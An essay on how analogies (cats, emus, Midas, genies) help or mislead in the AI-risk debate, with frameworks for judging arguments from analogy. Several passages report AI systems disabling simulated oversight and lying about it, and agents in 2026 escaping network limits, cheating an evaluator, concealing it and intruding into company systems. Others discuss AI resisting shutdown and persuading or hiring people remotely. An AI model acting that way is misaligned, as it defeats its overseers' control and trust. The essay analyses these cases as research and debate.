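# Analogies in the debate about AI risk: when comparisons help and when they mislead

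## What part do analogies play in the debate about AI risk?

In *Superintelligence*, a 2016 talk posted on his website Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski asked how the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, would get an unwilling cat into a cat carrier. Hawking could not do it, despite being much more intelligent than the cat, and Cegłowski argued that a brilliant machine with no body might be just as unable to get people to do things.

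An argument by analogy starts from a familiar case, notes how that case turns out, and infers that a less familiar one will turn out the same way. People on every side of the debate about advanced AI argue this way, drawing comparisons with cats, conquistadors, chimpanzees, genies and power stations. Some critics think they should mostly stop and argue directly about AI systems.

### The dispute

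The worry is that AI systems more capable than humans could escape human control. The extreme case is superintelligence, a system that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. The risk depends largely on alignment, the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend. Misalignment is more serious in more capable systems, and a misaligned superintelligence might be impossible to correct.

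Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the reasoning behind the worry roughly as follows.

1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so a system may end up with a goal that its makers did not mean.
2. Almost any goal gives a system reason to stay in operation, gather resources and keep its goal unchanged, because all of these help it to succeed.
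3. A system that can improve its own design may become far more capable in a short time, since each improvement helps with the next.
4. When people notice the mistake and try to shut the system down or change its goal, it will probably resist, for the reasons in step 2.
5. If it has become superintelligent by then, it can anticipate and counter whatever they try.

It is possible to reject one step and accept others. Someone who rejects the rapid self-improvement in step 3 can still accept that a misaligned system would have reasons to resist correction, but will expect people to have longer to notice the problem.

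Sceptics dispute the argument's claims about both the goals and the power of AI systems. The argument assumes that a highly intelligent system would not necessarily be benevolent. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts this with a Kantian tradition in which more rational beings are better at understanding what is moral and acting on it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, likewise doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some experts think AI systems will never acquire the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe, or that monitoring will detect dangerous behaviour in time, while others consider even human extinction plausible.

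A related reply is boxing, or confining an AI system so that it can affect the world only through restricted channels. Current practice is far from this. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks public arguments about AI risk into their premises. One of these premises is that developers train today's systems on internet-connected computers with no air gap (physical separation from outside networks).

Another objection is that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as misinformation and loss of privacy. This could be true even if the danger of extinction were real. Swoboda and colleagues doubt one of the objection's factual premises. They find no evidence that talk of extinction drove the boom in AI investment, and think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm.

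### Source, target and mapping

Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, treats two cases as analogous when their parts are related to one another in the same way, whether or not the parts themselves look alike. A standard classroom example compares electric current with water in pipes. The water system is the source, the familiar case that the reasoning starts from. The electric circuit is the target, the less familiar case that the reasoning is about. The mapping pairs parts of the source with parts of the target: the flow of water with the current, pressure with voltage, and a narrow stretch of pipe with a resistor.

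A student who knows that a narrow pipe lets less water through can now correctly infer that a larger resistance lets less current through. The same student might wrongly infer that a cut wire spills electricity onto the floor, as a cut pipe spills water. Both inferences come from the same mapping, and the student can tell which is right only by knowing about circuits. Gentner therefore counts evaluation as a separate stage, in which people check an inference against what they already know about the target.

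In Cegłowski's argument, Hawking stands for the machine, the cat for humanity, and the carrier for whatever the machine wants people to do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, replies with a fact about AI itself: a system with an internet connection can hire or persuade people to act for it, so it does not need a body of its own.

Sceptics rely on comparisons as heavily as the people they criticise. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) describes an influential April 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", in which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor group AI with electricity, the car and the internet. The worried side's term "intelligence explosion", the usual name for the self-improvement in step 3, is also a comparison, though few people still notice it.

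### Four uses of an analogy

An analogy can explain an idea, evoke a picture, suggest a hypothesis or supply evidence. These uses make very different demands on the comparison.

An analogy can explain something as long as its source is familiar, even if that source is fictional. An analogy meant only to evoke a picture needs even less. Cegłowski likens the AI of the alarming scenarios to a genie that grants every wish too literally. His listeners can picture this at once, whether or not any AI system behaves that way.

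A more serious use of analogy is to suggest a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives an example from 1934, when the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds against muscle spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously known only from morphine. He guessed that meperidine might also kill pain as morphine does, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually humans confirmed it. The analogy gave him a reason to run those tests, which supplied the evidence. Analogies of this kind can also fail. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought atoms were something like tuning forks, so they searched the light atoms emit for the frequency patterns of a vibrating body. Quantum theory later provided an entirely different explanation.

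Occasionally an analogy is strong evidence by itself. Engineers have predicted the stresses in a planned structure by measuring the flow of water through a model, which works because the same equations govern both. The encyclopedia places Thomas Reid's 1785 argument about life on other planets among the weak analogies. Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis. He had no equations linking orbits to life, and claimed only that the idea was "not unreasonable".

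Speakers can slide from the first use to the last without noticing. For example, King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, then found that he could not eat. His story is a standard and effective way to explain step 1 above, the gap between what people ask for and what they want. But it also leads people to imagine a single wish that takes effect at once and cannot be taken back, whereas developers routinely test, retrain and withdraw their systems.

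The story also suggests a hypothesis that researchers can test: a system trained to score well on some measure may satisfy the measure and miss its purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. That result is evidence for the hypothesis, at least for one way of training, and its strength doesn't depend on the myth. If the speaker finishes with "and we all know what happened to Midas", however, they are using the myth as evidence that AI will end in disaster. It isn't evidence of that, because a storyteller chose the ending.

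Reassuring analogies can also be mistaken for evidence. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport writes that he will start worrying about Tyrannosaurus paddocks once someone convinces him that cloning dinosaurs is close. The comparison clearly explains his view that precautions against something nobody can build are premature. It doesn't support that view, because whether superintelligence is as remote as a living Tyrannosaurus is the point in dispute. Newport also gave a direct reason, that the best coding models struggled to get past basic demonstrations. Readers could check that claim, and coding models have since moved beyond that stage.

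### What can happen and what probably will

One sound example is enough to establish a possibility claim, a claim that something can happen. The Wright brothers needed only one flight to show that a heavier-than-air machine can fly. A likelihood claim is a claim that something will probably happen, or will happen with a stated probability. One example cannot establish this kind of claim, and the first flight gave no indication of how many of the next hundred aeroplanes would crash.

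For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts in May and June 2026 how likely it is that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of the people alive within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if progress up to 2030 is rapid. These are judgements and not measured frequencies, and such a catastrophe need not involve a system escaping control. Each estimate is tied to a stated event, deadline and condition, so two people who disagree can at least tell what they disagree about, but an analogy cannot settle whether 2% or 10% is closer to the truth.

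Much of the confusion about what an analogy shows comes from the word "plausible." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calling an idea plausible can mean that it has a certain probability or only that it deserves investigation. When an analogy gives people reason to investigate an idea, they often treat it as evidence of how probable the idea is.

Showing that something is possible refutes anyone who says it cannot happen, but neither side can rely on possibility alone. Nobody can prepare for every possible disaster, so anyone who wants expensive precautions has to argue that this one is likely enough to justify them. Dismissing the danger requires an argument that it is very unlikely, and a single example of a clever creature that failed to get its way does not establish that.

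### Why the debate leans on comparisons

People arguing about AI risk turned to analogies because they had no theory to calculate from and, for most of the debate's history, no advanced systems to examine. American physicists had a theory in 1945, when, as Cegłowski recounts, they asked whether the first atomic bomb test might set the atmosphere on fire. They had never seen such an explosion, but they knew the laws of nuclear reactions well enough to calculate that the margin of safety was satisfactory. Nobody has comparable laws for minds. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all early figures in computing, raised the worry about AI decades before anyone could build a system that might justify it. In 2016 Cegłowski called AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology", and MIRI's reply conceded that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced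 AI was a huge problem. Archaeologists also rely on comparison when they interpret marks on ancient Peruvian pots by asking what living potters use such marks for.

The comparisons people think of depend partly on what they happen to remember. Gentner reports an experiment in which people had to make a persuasive analogy for a new situation and could use popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation resembled the film on the surface, 70% used it, compared with 30% when the two shared only their underlying structure. If people debating AI behave similarly, they will think first of geniuses, captives and robots, whether or not those are the most informative comparisons.

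By late 2026 researchers had much more evidence to work with. They can now study AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that tracking particular behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or replicating without human help, can make risk assessments more concrete. Only months earlier, in February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had named three conditions for a loss of control: the capability to undermine it, a propensity to use that capability, and a setting that allows it. Its evidence came largely from laboratories, where models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about doing so.

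Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. This account comes from *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts were appointed by the UN General Assembly. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that three conditions had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

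Direct evidence has not ended the argument. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, argues that self-serving hype about the breach steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. An article from the University of Sydney blames a gross failure of security governance at OpenAI and says the models were simply looking for loopholes that would solve the test they had been given. The panel also counts the neglect of basic cybersecurity as part of the immediate lesson, so the two readings are closer than they seem. Poor security explains how the agents got out, but it does much less to explain why they tried to hide their cheating.

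It no longer takes an analogy to show that AI agents can break out of a test and attack another company's systems. That doesn't settle how likely a severe loss of control is, and the panel gives neither a probability nor a date for one. Arguing from the agents of 2026 to a future superintelligence is still reasoning by analogy, though the agents are a much closer comparison than a cat. The panel warns that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. The agents' cheating also does not show that later systems, trained in other ways, will cheat.

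## How can one check whether an analogy supports its conclusion?

An AI agent is a closer comparison for a superintelligence than a cat is, but it is harder to say what makes a comparison close. The obvious answer is that the two things share many features. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Stuart Mill reasoned in 1843 that if two things agree in nine properties out of ten, there is a probability of 0.9 that they agree in any other.

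### Why counting similarities fails

Mill's reasoning works for balls drawn blindly from an urn. If nine of the ten balls drawn are white, the next will probably be white too. The reasoning doesn't work as well for properties, because nobody can say how many there are. Earth and Mars both orbit the sun, which might count as one similarity, or as several if years, seasons and sunrises are listed separately. People also don't choose properties blindly. Someone defending an analogy looks for similarities and an opponent looks for differences, so they can reach different counts for the same analogy.

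Agreeing on the number of similarities would not help much, because many similarities have no bearing on the conclusion. *Argumentation Schemes for Argument from Analogy* (Walton, 2014) discusses a logic textbook's example in which Lucy wants a car that uses little fuel. Her friend Tom's new Chevrolet uses little, so she expects the Chevrolet she is thinking of buying to do the same. Both cars have padded steering wheels, vinyl upholstery, tinted windows and white paint, but these features don't support her conclusion, while the cars' weight, body shape and tyres are relevant to it. If Lucy's car has a turbocharger and Tom's does not, that difference could outweigh everything the two interiors have in common.

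### Relations and systems of relations

Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983) offered an influential alternative to counting similarities. It separated attributes, which describe one thing, from relations, which link two or more. The sun's yellow color is an attribute, and a planet's revolving around the sun is a relation. People who hear that an atom is like the solar system conclude that electrons revolve around the nucleus, not that the nucleus is yellow. Similarly, "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

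Only some relations carry over when people compare the atom to the solar system. The sun is both hotter and more massive than its planets, but only the difference in mass has a counterpart in the atom. Gentner explains this by saying that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system, a preference she calls systematicity. The force between the sun and a planet is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Each body's acceleration is that force divided by its own mass, so the lighter body moves more and revolves around the heavier one. Changing one of these quantities therefore changes others. In the atom, electric charges replace the masses in the formula for the force, and the rest of the system keeps its form. Temperature plays no part in this system, so people leave it out of the analogy.

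When the system in the source contains something that people have not yet noticed in the target, they infer that the target has it too. Someone who hears that heat is like water, and thinks of a house as a vessel, can infer that a gap in the wall lets heat out, because a punctured vessel leaks. They may also know that the vessel has a lid, but nothing about heat follows from that.

For Gentner, evaluating an analogy includes checking the projected inference against known facts about the target and checking that the mapping is consistent, with each thing in the source standing for one thing in the target. An argument fails the consistency check if the cat stands for humanity in one sentence and for the machine in the next. If people are trying to solve a problem, the inference should also be relevant to it.

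Systematicity is a better guide to which analogies people find satisfying than to which conclusions are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a counterexample about life on Mars. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so simple organisms might live on Mars. Mars today matches Antarctica more fully than Mars did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But because cold hinders life, ancient Mars is more likely to have supported it, despite being less like Antarctica.

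Shared structure can also fail to support a conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as" applied to swans follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as" applied to lines. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but that is no reason to infer that lines of the same length do.

### The key relation

The comparison of Antarctica with Mars failed because it left out how temperature affects life. In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse required analogies to include connections of this kind. She set out an analogy as a table with the source in one column and the target in the other. Each row shows how the two cases resemble each other or differ, and each column shows how the features of one case depend on one another.

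Hesse called the known similarities the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy contains features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, quotes her example of someone who argues that the Moon has people because Earth does. The positive analogy includes the facts that both bodies are roughly spherical and lit by the sun, and the negative analogy includes Earth's oceans and thick atmosphere, which the Moon lacks. Inhabitants belong to the neutral analogy until someone finds out whether the Moon has any, and the conclusion of any such argument starts out in the neutral analogy too. Hesse thought the argument strong if the shared properties helped to cause human life on Earth, and weak or invalid if the Moon's differences tended to prevent such life.

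She laid down three requirements for an acceptable argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia finds each of them too strict.

- Source and target must share observable properties. This would exclude analogies in mathematics, and some of the most fruitful ones in physics, where the two cases share only the form of their equations.
- The shared features must be causally related to the outcome. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve things that lightning had in common with electricity in the laboratory, such as its colour, its crooked path and its sulphurous smell. Pointed metal attracted laboratory electricity, so he predicted that it would attract lightning. He knew of no causal link between the twelve features and the thirteenth, only that they went together, and he was right.
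- The target must not lack any essential property of the source. Physicists once treated heat as a flowing fluid, and by this standard the comparison became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. But the same picture still gives correct answers about how heat spreads along a metal bar. Whether a property is essential depends on what the argument is trying to show.

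Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on analogy, replaced these requirements with two broader ones in his articulation model. The first is a prior association, a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the outcome. This connection may be a cause, a proof, an explanation or a reliable correlation, so Franklin's argument meets the requirement. The second is the potential for generalisation, meaning there is no compelling reason to deny that the same connection could hold in the target.

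Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, illustrates the method with geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. The analogous conjecture is that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given total edge length. Bartha starts from the proof for rectangles. If the sides are x and y and the perimeter is fixed, then x + y is a constant c, and the area is x(c − x). Calculus shows that this is largest when x = c/2, which makes the sides equal. The proof uses formulas for perimeter and area, the fixed perimeter, and a method for finding a maximum. All of these have counterparts for boxes, so the conjecture is worth pursuing, and it is true. A box has eight corners and a rectangle has four, but this difference doesn't matter because the proof doesn't use corners.

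Arguments about the world usually rely on a cause rather than a proof. The key relation is the relation in the source that produces the outcome we infer for the target. A difference between source and target, called a disanalogy, matters only if it affects the key relation.

A series of British court cases illustrates how to separate the differences that matter to an analogy from those that do not. In 1932 the House of Lords ruled that a manufacturer of ginger beer owed a duty of care to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in the bottle. The duty arose because such harm was foreseeable and the customer had no chance to examine the contents. A court later extended the principle to engineers whose negligent repair made a lift collapse. Another court refused to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects.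 The courts grouped the lift with the ginger beer, although a lift is much more like a crane, because they cared about whether the injured person had a chance to inspect the product.

Bartha turns his two conditions into a test. The investigator lists the critical factors, which are the features of the source on which the outcome depends. At least one of them must be known to be present in the target, and none may be known to be absent. Bartha claims only that an argument that passes has a conclusion worth investigating.

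An analogy can pass this test simply because people know little about the target, since a factor that nobody has looked into cannot count against the argument. A standard textbook guideline, by contrast, treats an analogy as weaker the less anyone knows about the two cases. The test and the guideline can be reconciled, because people who know little about the target can't rule the conclusion out but also have little reason to think it likely.

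### A strong analogy and a weak one

Schaumann guessed that meperidine might relieve pain because it curved the tails of mice as morphine does, and his argument meets these standards well. The two drugs were also chemically similar. He could not have listed everything that makes a drug relieve pain, but the curved tail was an informative sign because it was so rare. Morphine was the only precedent, and it relieved pain. If a dozen other compounds had curved tails without relieving pain, each would have been a reason to doubt that meperidine relieved it.

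Reid's argument for life on other planets has a longer list of similarities, which also includes sunlight and, for several planets, moons. To infer life from these similarities, Reid needed to explain which of them make Earth habitable. Sunlight is a reasonable candidate, much better than moons, but Reid treats them alike.

Philosophers have disagreed about how bad the argument is. Susan Stebbing found it "suggestive", since Reid concluded so little, while Mill dismissed it because people knew so little about the planets. Their views may not conflict, given the two senses of "plausible". The similarities Reid listed are still true, but astronomers have since learned that the surface of Venus is hot enough to melt lead and that Jupiter has no solid surface. These differences affect whether creatures like those on Earth could live there, and nothing on Reid's list indicated them.

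### Norton's objection and Bartha's reply

Norton thinks it is a mistake to look for a general test. In the simplest argument from analogy, one thing has a property, another thing resembles it, and so the second thing is inferred to have the property too. Arguments of this form led people to expect canals on Mars, water in the dark "seas" of the Moon, and an invisible medium, the ether, that carries light as air carries sound. A 1936 logic textbook tried to repair the form by requiring a causal connection between the shared property and the inferred one. But living underwater is causally connected to having gills, and whales live underwater without them. Norton expects every further repair to leave something to intuition. Textbooks, he notes, warn against false analogies with examples that readers already know are false. Such examples would not have helped an early nineteenth-century physicist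 decide whether the ether existed.

Norton thinks a good analogy is supported by a particular fact that covers both cases, which he calls the fact of analogy. Through his telescope, Galileo saw bright points in the dark part of the Moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. They grew and then merged with the lit part, as mountain peaks on Earth catch the sun before the plains do. The fact of analogy is that straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows in both places. Once Galileo accepted this, he could use geometry to infer that the Moon had mountains and that the highest rose about four miles. He hardly needed the comparison with Earth, since a head turning in a lantern-lit room would have worked as well, with the tip of the nose lighting up before the rest of it.

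Norton's account of the liquid drop model shows scientists judging an analogy without any general rule. In the 1930s physicists compared the nucleus of an atom with a drop of liquid. If a nucleus contains A particles, its volume is proportional to A and its surface area to A^(2/3). Physicists gave the nucleus, like a drop, a surface energy proportional to that area. This energy tends to hold the nucleus together, while the electric repulsion between its Z protons tends to push it apart. The model implies that the nucleus is stable only while Z²/A stays below about 42. For uranium-238 the figure is 35.5, close enough to that limit that uranium's ability to split is not very surprising.

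In a standard textbook on nuclear physics, John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed the similarities and differences between a nucleus and a drop of liquid, and suspected that the analogy was "only very superficial". They tested it by working out what the model implied and comparing that with measurements, rather than by weighing one list against the other. The model was poor at predicting the energy levels of nuclei but good at predicting the limit at which they split. The same comparison can therefore support one conclusion about its target and fail to support another, which is a good reason to judge each argument rather than the thing chosen for comparison.

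Bartha agrees that there is no universal logic of analogy and says he never meant to supply one. He accepts Norton's account of Galileo, because optics already gave independent support to the fact that covered both Earth and Moon. But often nobody has such a fact. The physicists who compared atoms with tuning forks had no separate reason to believe that the two vibrate alike, since that was what they were trying to find out. Archaeologists interpret the motifs in ancient European cave art partly by comparison with the art of the San people of southern Africa, who use similar images for religious ideas and hallucinatory experiences. It is hard to state a reliable generalisation about human beings that would justify this comparison. In cases like these, investigators are still looking for the covering fact, so they cannot start from it. They can still ask what the outcome depends on in the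 source, and whether anything is known to prevent it in the target.

Bartha seems right about the start of an inquiry, when no one has yet established a fact that covers both cases and an analogy mostly gives a reason to look further. Norton seems right about the end, when someone has established such a fact and the conclusion can be nearly as secure as the fact itself. Arguments about superintelligence are usually still at the first stage because we lack a theory of minds.

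### Tests from argument and policy

People who meet an analogy in a debate can rarely check it against a proof or a physical law. Walton suggests three critical questions they can ask instead. Do the two cases differ in ways that weaken the similarity? Is the conclusion right in the case the analogy draws on? Is there another similar case in which a different conclusion is right?

Walton applies them to an argument that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson published in 1971. You wake up to find that music lovers have kidnapped you and connected your kidneys to a famous violinist, who will die unless you stay connected for nine months. Thomson expects you to agree that you may disconnect yourself, and concludes that a woman may likewise end a pregnancy. Walton points out that the kidnapped person had no choice about being connected. The argument therefore still holds, but only for pregnancies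 in which the woman had no choice either, such as those that result from rape.

The source case in Thomson's analogy is invented, which is less of a problem for her than it would be for a forecaster. She needs readers to make a moral judgement about the violinist, and they can do that for an imaginary case. A forecaster needs to know how events turned out somewhere, and an invented case such as the story of Midas can't show that.

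One can answer Walton's question about another case with a counter-analogy, a source about as similar to the target as the original one but pointing to the opposite conclusion. Lawyers use these constantly. HYPO, a computer program, models legal argument in three steps. One side cites a past case with the outcome it wants. The other side cites a case that went the opposite way, or points out a difference between the first case and the present one. The first side then tries to show that the opposing case differs from the present one in some important respect. A counter-analogy therefore doesn't refute an argument by itself, but it makes both sides say which features decided each case and which of those the target has.

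Officials who argue from history can use a similar method. Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Ernest May, a historian, based their book *Thinking in Time* on a course they taught at Harvard on the use of history in government. *The use of history for business decision makers* (2011) summarises their method. The official takes several past cases that come to mind, instead of just one, and for each lists its similarities to the present, then its differences, and then what these imply.

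One of their examples is the American swine flu scare of 1976. According to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (2006), the 1918 pandemic was much on people's minds when a new one seemed to threaten. Public health officials began a mass vaccination campaign, but the pandemic never came. History News Network recounts that they stopped it two months later, after reports that 500 people had developed a paralysing nerve disease following the injection and that more than 30 of them had died.

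Officials could have listed the differences from 1918, when doctors had neither flu vaccines nor antibiotics for the pneumonia that often followed. They could also have listed other cases, such as the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, which were far less deadly. The two lists would have shown them how much of their alarm was based on 1918 alone. The lists could not have ruled out a pandemic, and the fact that none came does not prove that it was foolish to prepare.

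At a planning meeting, an expert named Alexander asked the others what new information, for example about when or where outbreaks occurred, would make them change course. He never got an answer. Neustadt and May were most impressed by this question because answering it would have forced the group to say what it believed about the causes of pandemics and why.

The method also works on more recent threats. In a manifesto for applied history published by Harvard's Belfer Center, Graham Allison and Niall Ferguson discussed American policy toward the jihadist group ISIS. They inferred that officials saw ISIS as a new al-Qaeda and hoped to cripple it by killing its leaders. That plan assumed that the group's command structure couldn't survive without them. Allison and Ferguson suspected that ISIS was a network with no real head, in which case the analogy would fail on the point the plan depended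 on. Their own first search for precedents included 50 earlier cases.

### Five questions

For all their disagreements, these accounts can be boiled down to five questions that anyone can put to an analogy.

1. Are the facts about the source right? This combines Walton's question about the conclusion in the source with Neustadt and May's insistence on checking history. They tell of a diplomatic crisis under President Carter over a Soviet brigade in Cuba. Officials assumed that the troops were a new provocation, and as The New York Review of Books notes, nobody involved had asked when the unit arrived. That was a mistake about the present dispute's own past, but people make the same mistake about the cases they compare it with.
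2. Which relation produces the outcome there? This is Hesse's causal requirement in the broader form that Bartha gave it. Gentner's work explains why the answer should be a relation and not a shared attribute.
3. Does the target have that relation, with nothing known to block it? This comes from Bartha's potential for generalisation and from Hesse's rule against essential differences. Walton's question about differences belongs here too, once it is limited to those that affect the key relation.
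4. Is there an equally close counter-analogy? Walton asks this directly, and Neustadt and May's habit of listing several cases is a way to find one.
5. What does direct evidence about the target show? Gentner has people check each inference against what they know of the target, and Norton thinks that facts about the target do most of the work. Alexander's question is useful here as well, because it asks people to say in advance which evidence would change their minds.

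If the facts about the source are wrong, the comparison can still illustrate an idea but cannot support it. If nobody can name the key relation, there is little reason to expect the outcome to carry over, unless many varied features have always accompanied that outcome, as with Franklin's lightning. If the key relation is blocked, the conclusion that depends on it fails, but others drawn from the same source may still hold. An unanswered counter-analogy leaves the question open. Good direct evidence overrides all these considerations, as it did for the liquid drop.

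People can go through the whole list honestly and still disagree. Bartha's test depends on picking out the critical factors, and *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* objects that words such as "critical", "relevant" and "essential" remain ambiguous in his account. In a well-understood field, experts mostly agree on what is critical. When the question is how machines that nobody has built will behave, two well-informed people may name different key relations for the same story, and the list gives them no way to choose between them. It can still show them that they disagree about which relations are key.

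The conclusion of a bad analogy can still be true. If a probe finds microbes on Mars, Reid's 1785 argument for life there will still be a bad one, but anyone who denied life on Mars because the argument was bad will have been wrong.

The answers also do not give the probability that the conclusion is true. Schaumann could have answered all five questions well and still not known whether meperidine's chance of relieving pain was one in three or nine in ten. To estimate that chance, he would have needed to know how often equally promising compounds had worked before. Forecasters call the set of past cases they use to judge a new one a reference class.

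## What do humans' dealings with cats, emus and gorillas show about the power of intelligence?

Both sides of the AI debate draw on humans' long history with less intelligent animals. Sceptics point to animals that people failed to control, while those worried about AI point to animals whose survival now depends on us. Forecasters can't use these cases as a reference class, because each side picks the animals that suit it. The cases can still help show what intelligence needs to produce power.

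### Cegłowski's cats and emus

In the talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski makes three arguments from animals, with the second and third each meant to fix a weakness in the one before. He uses the first, about Hawking's cat, to suggest that a machine without a body might be unable to talk people into things. He adds that if the gap in intelligence is large enough, a machine may be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat.

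Hawking's paralysis could explain his trouble with the cat, so Cegłowski replaces him with Einstein, who he says was burly and muscular. If the cat still refuses, Einstein has to use force, and his intelligence doesn't help with that. Cegłowski concludes that even an AI with a body might struggle to get people to do what it wants.

Einstein is one man with no equipment, so Cegłowski adds the example of the Australian soldiers who used machine guns against emus in the 1930s. As he tells it, the birds scattered, avoided pitched battles and won. An organised group with modern technology can therefore fail against much less intelligent creatures.

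These arguments show at most that superior intelligence doesn't guarantee control, but Cegłowski lists them among his reasons for rejecting superintelligence as a risk to humanity. People still argue this way. In June 2026, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* retold the story of Hawking's cat with approval.

### Gray's replies

Matthew Gray answered Cegłowski point by point in 2017, in MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. He replies to the example of Hawking's cat by arguing that an internet connection can replace a body. Software already trades shares, he notes, and a connected AI system could also open an email account, telephone people, rent computing power and copy itself onto the rented machines. If it needed a cat in a carrier, it could hire someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

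Gray says that Einstein doesn't need force either if he has time to train the cat with rewards. Gray puts more weight on the fact that people, unlike cats, cooperate with strangers and act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so someone can persuade, hire or blackmail them using only text or speech. These abilities put humans far ahead of cats, but they also make humans easier to influence from a distance.

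Gray argues that the emu campaign proves little on its own, because repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptive side. People used to fight rats with clubs and cats, and now they use traps, poison and birth control. Researchers have developed a mosquito gene that makes males father only sons, who inherit the gene and do the same, until too few females remain to sustain the population. Gray admits that human dominance over other species is imperfect, but he thinks it is growing quickly as knowledge accumulates.

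Rats and mosquitoes still survive, however, and people needed centuries to get this far. Gray's examples also leave out an advantage humanity would have if it were the weaker side. Unlike rats, people who survived a first clash with an AI system could study what happened, warn everyone else and change how they build and run such systems. How much this would help depends on whether the survivors could still act, and on how much faster the system learns than they do.

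### What happened to the emus

Cegłowski's humorous emu story is his only example of an organised group failing. In 1932 about 20,000 emus moved onto wheat farms in Western Australia, where farmers had cleared the land and supplied water for their livestock. The army sent Major Meredith and two soldiers with two machine guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition.

Cegłowski describes motorised troops with guns mounted on fast trucks. Meredith once put a gun on a truck, but the truck couldn't catch the emus and the ride was too rough for the gunner to fire. Another time, the soldiers ambushed more than a thousand birds, but the gun jammed after twelve kills. The government withdrew the soldiers after six days, amid bad press, and sent them back the following week. When the campaign ended on 10 December, Meredith claimed 986 confirmed kills from 9,860 rounds, a suspiciously neat ten rounds per bird.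 He also claimed that another 2,500 emus had died of their wounds, a figure that at least one historian thinks is greatly inflated.

The campaign failed, but it involved only three men and lasted about five weeks. The state also paid bounties for dead emus. In six months of 1934, hunters claimed 57,034 bounties, more than fifty times Meredith's count. Farmers put up fences to keep the birds out. When they asked for soldiers again in 1934, 1943 and 1948, the government refused.

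The hunters were no more intelligent than the soldiers, but there were more of them, they had more time, and each had a reason to keep going. This fits Gray's view that the stronger side eventually finds better methods, although the emus survived those methods too. At most, Cegłowski's argument shows that a small force with the wrong tools can lose to a scattered opponent. That might well apply to an AI system's first attempt at something, but it is no reason to expect the tenth attempt to fail.

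### The cat case in detail

Cegłowski's cat analogy does badly on the first of the five questions from the previous section, because the facts about its source are shaky. People get unwilling cats into carriers every day, with food, a towel or help from a second person. Hawking had carers and a speech synthesiser, so unless he was alone with the cat, he would presumably have asked a carer to do it.

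The analogy therefore depends mainly on Hawking having no way to use his intelligence to affect the cat. The cat doesn't understand him, he can't lift it, and he has no helper in the story. The table compares his position with that of an AI system with an internet connection.

| Feature | Hawking and the cat | An AI system and people | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared language | The cat understands a few words at most | Both sides use language fluently | Removes the main obstacle |
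| Hired help | None in the story | The system can pay or persuade people to act for it | Removes the need for a body |
| Time | One attempt | Many attempts, until someone notices and stops it | Usually helps the system |
| Numbers | One man and one cat | Possibly many copies, and billions of people | Could help either side |
| Tools | A carrier | Whatever software and accounts the system can reach | Depends on the restrictions |

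The differences in language and hired help both affect the relation the analogy depends on, so the argument fails for any system with a connection that lets it talk to people and hire them. The difference in numbers doesn't favor one side as clearly. Gray points out that digital systems can be copied and can pass on what they learn, but people can also warn one another, while cats can't warn each other about carriers.

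The argument is partly right, because a mind that can't reach anything can't do much, however clever it is. This supports limiting what AI systems can reach, but it is little reason to think them harmless once they are connected.

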